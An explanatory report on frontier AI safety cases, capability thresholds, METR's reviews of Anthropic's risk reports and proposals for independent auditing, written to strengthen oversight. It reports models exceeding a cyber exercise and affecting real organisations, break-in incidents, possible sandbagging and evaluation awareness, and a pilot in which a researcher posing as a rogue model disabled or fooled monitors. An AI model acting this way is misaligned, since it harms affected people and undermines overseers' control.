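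The resignations also complicate the claim that high scores attract staff. Some researchers choose an employer for its safety record and may leave if they stop trusting it. That gives developers a reason to take safety seriously, but they don't have to publish anything to keep these researchers, who can judge safety from internal results. If dissatisfied researchers leave, the developer also loses the people most likely to insist on publishing a bad result.

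## Judging a model safe because it lacks dangerous abilities

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. Anthropic made this argument when it cited Mythos 5.1's weaknesses to place the model below the higher biological threshold. Developers have relied heavily on such arguments because they can test a model's abilities better than they can test how it will behave. These arguments also save work, because if a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it matters much less whether it would refuse or whether its filters work.

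### Why the frameworks start with ability

METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached.

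Most thresholds are verbal descriptions rather than scores. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No single test measures that, so the company has to choose proxy tests and judge what the results mean. Microsoft uses verbal thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but it is useful only if the benchmark resembles the danger.

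### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra model

OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 2, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, works like this:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model for each field, describing how a model could lead to severe harm, and an internal safety group approves it.
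2. OpenAI derives the levels from the threat model. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no precedent.
3. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability and compare the results with the levels.
4. If the model is High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. If it is Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even for a model it never plans to release.

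The fourth step helps explain why OpenAI paused Astra's development in August, before it had a product to sell. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that internal tests had shown significant progress in agentic coding and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *AI #181* noted that OpenAI classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity but still planned a wide release. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

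When a model is below the High threshold, OpenAI can argue that it would add little to what attackers can already do. Astra crossed that threshold, so OpenAI had to argue instead that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient.

### Four kinds of argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to developers of advanced AI into four kinds.

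| Argument | What the developer claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Dangerous-capability tests |
| Control | It might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this | Tests of safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as intended | Evidence about propensity |
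| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Evidence that the advisers are reliable |

Deference arguments are for systems that people can no longer assess themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) finds that current safety cases typically use the other three arguments, which are inability, control and trustworthiness, though the paper calls trustworthiness "alignment".

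A simple formula shows how these three arguments fit together. For harm that a model causes by acting on its own,

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and trying)

An inability argument makes the first factor small. If a developer is justifiably 99% sure that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the risk is at most 1%, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards would certainly fail. Once the model is clearly able, the first factor is 1, and only the other two can keep the risk low. For example, the risk would again be 1% if there were a 10% chance that the model tries and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail.

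These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the last two factors that well. The conditions in the formula also matter, because a model able to cause a catastrophe is probably better at getting round safeguards too. A failure rate that testers measured on a weaker model may therefore be too low.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines all three arguments. Of its eight claims, the first is about inability, the next three are about how the models tend to behave, and the fifth and sixth are about whether safeguards would prevent harm. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. If they did, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

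### How far below the threshold is far enough

A test gives a lower bound on ability, so a score just under a threshold doesn't establish inability. The developer needs something closer to this:

measured score + gain from better elicitation + gain from new tools before the next test < threshold

Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold at a score of 60 on some test, and its model scores 35. A better set-up might add 12 points, about what McFadyen and colleagues gained on Humanity's Last Exam by letting models use more computing. New tools might add another 9 before the next round of testing, bringing the score to 56, only 4 points below the threshold. If the better set-up instead added 66 points, as one did in the buffer-overflow case, the model would be far over the threshold. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous abilities could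 appear unexpectedly, but a developer still has to guess how large the margin should be.

Testers also need tasks that the model fails. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit with those tasks. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fit the trend from earlier models. METR had also seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a clear failure on a task that the dangerous activity requires.

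Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" in its August report, but was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Three months later, after receiving extensive non-public data from Anthropic, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence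 that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

An early-warning threshold is supposed to give a developer time to prepare, so if well-informed people can't tell whether a model has crossed it, the developer should probably act as though it has.

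### What a developer can show after the threshold

Once a model passes the threshold for dangerous abilities, its developer needs evidence that its safeguards work and that the model behaves well. Safeguards can have gaps that go undetected. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous exchanges, and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already treats its best models as past the lower threshold in this field, so its safety case relies heavily on the filters.

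Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses, including a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed its models' written reasoning to considerable grading pressure during training. If a model gets better grades for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does, and testers learn less from reading it.

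Evidence about propensity is better at showing bad behaviour than at ruling it out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5. In nine of them, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Nine runs are enough to show that the model sometimes does this. But even if it had stayed within the exercise in all 43, its failure rate could still have been as high as about 7%, by the rule of three.

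Developers can also search records of what their models have done. Anthropic first looked for break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic later came across while gathering material for METR, and in August it found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as bad as the four. The larger search is much more reassuring than the first, though it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.

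### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on. The report rated the risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

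Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the newer claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

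METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards or the alignment training. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted the inability argument and gave much less weight to the control and trustworthiness arguments.

Jurkovic and colleagues were far more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

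METR's two conclusions are compatible. If a model is very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the product in the formula is small whatever the other two factors are, so one can accept that the risk is low without accepting that the model is aligned. However, this reasoning depends on the judgement about ability, and in June METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's software skills. That doesn't refute the October judgement, because to cause a catastrophe a model would need more than software skills. It would also have to carry out a harmful plan without anyone stopping it. But METR was relying on a judgement about the model's limits when it had not found those limits with its hardest tasks.

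Anthropic commented on the review before publication. METR made minor wording changes and improved a point of method, but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded some of the same weaknesses in its report, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. METR expects different terms for later reviews because Anthropic has agreed to give some METR staff much wider access.

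In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very low risk from automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because newer evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

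In both cases, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because the models were not capable enough, but found Anthropic's other evidence inadequate. That reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 since the date the October review covers, so it can't assume METR's agreement applies to them.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that the system of tests and thresholds puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Leading researchers have warned since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is. The critics argue that a company that wants to continue such research should have to show that it won't kill everyone. Instead, companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, and outside testers do much of that work. The critics add that these testers don't claim to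 certify any model as safe.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a rule needs a trigger that somebody can test. Testers can check, at least roughly, whether a model has a particular ability. But no finite set of tests could prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so a rule that required such proof would in practice be a ban. Some of the critics do want a ban, and for them this is no objection. But anyone who wants to allow some models and stop others needs a way to tell them apart, and ability is what testers can measure best.

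The reply is right about the trigger, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. A company can use a capability threshold and still have to show that its model is below it. The difference matters only when the evidence is inconclusive:

| Evidence about the threshold | If the developer must show the model is below it | If others must show the model is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
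| Inconclusive | Extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Clearly above | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

When models were weak, most results belonged in the top row, and the question rarely came up. More results are now inconclusive because models have become too capable for the tests.

The burden of proof can also shift over time. The United States did not require proof that new drugs work until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and by then it had a drug regulator and established ways to run trials. This is a reason to develop tests now, even for people who think today's rules are far too weak. The precedent is less reassuring if the first AI disaster could be too severe to recover from.

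Current frameworks treat doubt differently. Anthropic took on the burden of proof when it applied the stronger biological protections to Mythos 5.1 despite its doubts. OpenAI's framework puts that burden on the company once a model is rated High, since OpenAI may not release the model until it has reduced the risk enough. But in both cases the company judges its own evidence.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young field, and the scores reflect what companies had written rather than what they did. Still, some of the gaps bear directly on the burden of proof. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a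 pause. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors', so they could all lower their standards together.

A commitment to stop gives the burden of proof its force. If a company must pause when it can't show that the risk is acceptable, doubt delays its work, so it has a strong reason to look for better evidence. That reason is much weaker if the company may continue anyway. In the METR survey, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

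Anthropic has since loosened its own policy. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged, the company abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. A company that stops alone may not stay there. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but it applies just as well when the evidence points to danger as when it is merely unclear.

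## What an independent audit would consist of

Under the frameworks developers use today, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether its evidence of safety is good enough. In an independent audit, an outside party would check that decision, using information the public can't see.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. It defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. The plan covers only companies whose models are within a year of the best and whose weights are private, so it largely leaves out developers of open models. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of the audits and so have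 an interest in the plan.

### How an audit differs from other outside tests

An auditor would check things such as whether the developer left out a bad result or followed its own release policy. Anyone with a paid account can run a benchmark on the model, but they can't learn either of these things from the score.

| Work by outsiders | What they can usually see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
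| Running a public benchmark | The product on sale | How the product scores |
| Red-teaming under contract | Whatever the contract allows | Which attacks worked |
| Government testing | Early versions, sometimes with written reasoning and internal documents | What those versions can do and how well their safeguards hold |
| Audit | Models, records and staff | Whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard |

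Government testers come closest to auditors. The UK AI Security Institute and the US centre, CAISI, have found faults that developers fixed before release. But they have mostly tested particular models, not the companies behind them. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in finance. They doubt that governments could do all the auditing, because governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists.

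People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Yet Brundage and colleagues count METR's later review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage among the first audits, though at the lowest level. Developers tend to use a narrower term. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical abilities and safeguards. An assessment can meet this definition without examining how the company makes its decisions.

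### Why the auditor should examine the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all the incidents except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. They chose to leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

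They also argue that an auditor can be right about one model but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor who examined only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would miss Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser safeguards, as well as the helpful-only copy inside the company. An auditor who approved the biological filters might not learn that one later stopped covering some traffic. Anyone who stole the weights would get a model without any external filters, however good the public product was.

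A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single chat but answer harmless-looking pieces of it in several chats, or carry out those pieces as an agent. In other cases, a model with worrying tendencies is safe enough because the controls around it are strong.

The auditor studies the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing may have trained or used a model the auditor doesn't know about. Interviews with staff can reveal whether people follow the written procedures, and records show who had the authority to delay a release.

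Some of what an audit examines changes much faster than the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring filters and settings continuously by automated means. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about six months, so a yearly certificate for a single model would be of little use. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a conclusion. If every small update did, auditors would have little time for anything but recertification.

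### What access gives the auditor

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity or of the probabilities it gives to possible words. With "white-box" access, evaluators can see everything inside the model and retrain it.

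Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, the cases where a model has a dangerous ability and the test misses it. An evaluator who can retrain the model may bring out knowledge that prompts alone would not. Evaluators who know which tests the developer ran, and how, can look for what the developer missed. With more time, they can also repeat a surprising result, which reduces false alarms.

Outside evaluators have often had little time to test a model. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

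Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, a helpful-only version could assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and someone who evaluates several companies may carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, separate duties, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These measures take up employees' time, which is harder to avoid just before a launch.

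### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL) because two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. The level describes how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, given what the auditor saw and had to assume.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditors see | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
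| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
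| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus inspections of hardware and sites | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if investment in the higher levels began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, because that level depends on tamper-proof records of what every important chip is doing.

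The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors look for mistakes and carelessness at all four levels, but at the top two they also look for deliberate deception. This takes far more work because they can no longer use the company's own records without checking them.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that "this model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". Before testing this, the auditors have to settle who wants the help, what that person could find without the model, and how much help beyond that is meaningful. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted criteria that are detailed enough, so the auditors would probably start with the developer's own threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold, for example, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training.

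At AAL-1, the auditors spend a few weeks testing several versions of the model with biology questions that the developer hasn't seen. They switch the filters off to measure what the model knows, then on to see what gets through. If they find nothing alarming, they can report that they got no meaningful help from the model in that time and with those methods. They have to trust the developer's account of how it trained the model and its assurance that the versions they tested match the one on sale. They also can't rule out an ability that better elicitation would bring out.

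At AAL-2, auditors have months to work. They rerun a sample of the developer's own biology tests and remove each safeguard in turn. They look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose, and compare its statistical signature with that of the public version. They also read the records of the release decision and interview the people who made it. They could discover that the developer ran twelve biology tests and published only the eight most reassuring, but they would probably not find a separate biology model that the developer had kept secret.

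At AAL-3, the auditors could find that secret model by comparing the company's computing records with its declared training runs. They could also check the training data for dangerous virology and retrain the model to see how easily an ability returns. Automated monitoring would alert them if a filter failed, and should catch a fault like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a classifier within days.

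Auditors at AAL-4 assume the company may be trying to cheat. Separate teams inspect data centres at short notice, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues want this level to be strong enough to support an agreement between the United States and China.

But "meaningful" is no clearer at AAL-4 than at AAL-1. Higher levels make it much harder for a company to mislead its auditors. They help much less in establishing whether scores on virology questions predict what an attacker could achieve in a laboratory, which is a scientific problem that even a completely honest company might be unable to solve.

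### Measurement problems an audit can reduce

Selective reporting is the easiest problem for an audit to reduce. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and leaves the four worst out of its model card. If auditors pick 10 of the 40 at random, the probability that they miss all four is

C(36, 10)/C(40, 10) ≈ 0.30

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. If they pick 20, the probability falls to about 0.05. Reading all 40 reduces it to zero, as long as the developer's list of tests is complete. At AAL-2 the auditors have to assume that it is.

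An audit also helps when a developer can't publish its evidence. Detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker, and a description of a filter could help someone get around it. Auditors can read both and publish a conclusion.

An independent audit can only partly correct for weak elicitation. Outsiders bring different methods, which sometimes reveal an ability that the developer's staff missed, but the result is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

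### Measurement problems that remain

Auditors have no better measure of a model's propensities than developers do. They can check that a developer ran its behavioural tests as described, but they cannot turn those tests into an accepted measure of how the model will behave in real use.

Rare failures would also remain hard to rule out, though auditors inside a company can look at real use as well as tests. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review about 9 million of them. An auditor could take a random sample of the other 472 million and check them by hand. If all the transcripts in a sample of 3,000 were clean, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 0.1%, or about 470,000 bad transcripts. The sample would be good evidence that the search had not missed a common problem, but very weak evidence about whether it had missed a handful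 of disasters.

Evaluation awareness affects an auditor's tests as much as a developer's, because a model can recognise either as a test. Records of real work don't have this problem, and auditors with access to a model's internals can look for awareness that the model doesn't put into words. But records of real work cover only situations that have already arisen, and the methods for reading internal activity produce errors.

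### What the auditors should disclose

Readers who can't see the evidence need to know how the auditors worked. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, its scope, what the auditors excluded and why, and their conclusions and any reservations, with the reasoning behind them. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted copy.

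*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important parts of this information, including conflicts of interest and the type of access. A finding of "no dangerous ability" means much less after four days of black-box testing than after four months with the weights, and without the form a reader may not be able to tell which kind of testing was done.

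### METR's pilot with four developers

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that was much closer to a company-wide audit (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and studied non-public information, including how the companies used the models in their own work. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, the pilot produced a private report on each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four.

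METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they would try, and whether safeguards would stop them.

METR tested ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, it gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and relied more on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

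METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR thinks regular assessments of a company are much more promising for this kind of risk than a report on one model at its launch, and Brundage and colleagues argue the same.

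Even with this access, METR had to take some things on trust. Its confidence in the monitoring rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It later emerged that Anthropic's training had put considerable grading pressure on its models' written reasoning. This need not contradict the company's statement, which was about intentions. But auditors at AAL-2 would also have looked at samples of the training logs.

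### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn, both companies began letting evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this matters. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

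Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise, but the resulting arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
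| Subject | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo may explain its conditions and limitations publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

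*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and a workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

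OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

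Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept that promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two organizations have not settled the details.

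The pilots are still a clear improvement on earlier tests. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but has four months for its pilot. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. The ban on results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction, because evaluators work inside a company partly to find risks that arise before release.

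Developers also want time to respond. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Computer security has the same custom because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that managers ignored a warning, so delaying it would mainly protect the company's reputation.

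### Who pays

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts, as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't remove the problem, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The defence is that no such fund exists yet and that waiting for one would mean having fewer evaluators now. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one client. But it has another conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and those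 businesses are more likely to do so if they believe the models are safe. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting for this reason.

Accountants treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there may not be enough developers to support several such firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might need to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other work. They would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

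An evaluator is more independent if it refuses payment, but it may still depend on the company for access. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR took none for its six days of on-site work on the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Both still needed OpenAI's permission. An evaluator that expects to ask for permission again has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

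### Friends, colleagues and one movement

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks that under such rules METR might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic altogether.

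METR can reply that it declares its ties and that its published reviews have criticised Anthropic sharply. Those reviews are evidence of independence, although METR has usually agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. A stronger reply is that few people know enough about frontier models to audit them, and most of them have worked with each other. To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company, require other auditors to declare theirs, and give people who recently left a developer only narrow technical tasks.

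These rules wouldn't remove shared beliefs. Many evaluators and many of the developers' safety researchers belong to the same community of people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Evaluators may too readily trust colleagues who share their worries, or they may exaggerate the danger because they expected to find it. They may also neglect harms that interest them less. METR's pilot was about loss of control, so a reader would have learned little from it about bias or emotional dependence.

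Adding auditors from other backgrounds is the best remedy, so Accenture's involvement has some value despite its conflicts of interest. Publishing the methods also helps, because people who don't share an auditor's beliefs can then check the work.

### What redaction removes

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of its research, to avoid helping rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

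A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the basis for these redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Anthropic has a fair point, since a report that rivals could use to speed up their research would make the risk worse. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything commercially valuable. A better answer is to give the full report to someone independent of both the company and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose this at AAL-3, where an oversight body would read the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,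 which is better than showing it to no one, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

### Too few people and too little power

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff to watch a company of Anthropic's size. Six people can't follow every training run, and an audit of the whole company would need specialists in biology, security, hardware and management as well as in language models. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire other firms for the skills it lacks and take responsibility for the result.

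Money may help. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, far more than the estimated cost of even an AAL-4 audit. But Anthropic notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Hiring thousands of people before anyone has agreed on good practice could produce many superficial audits. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

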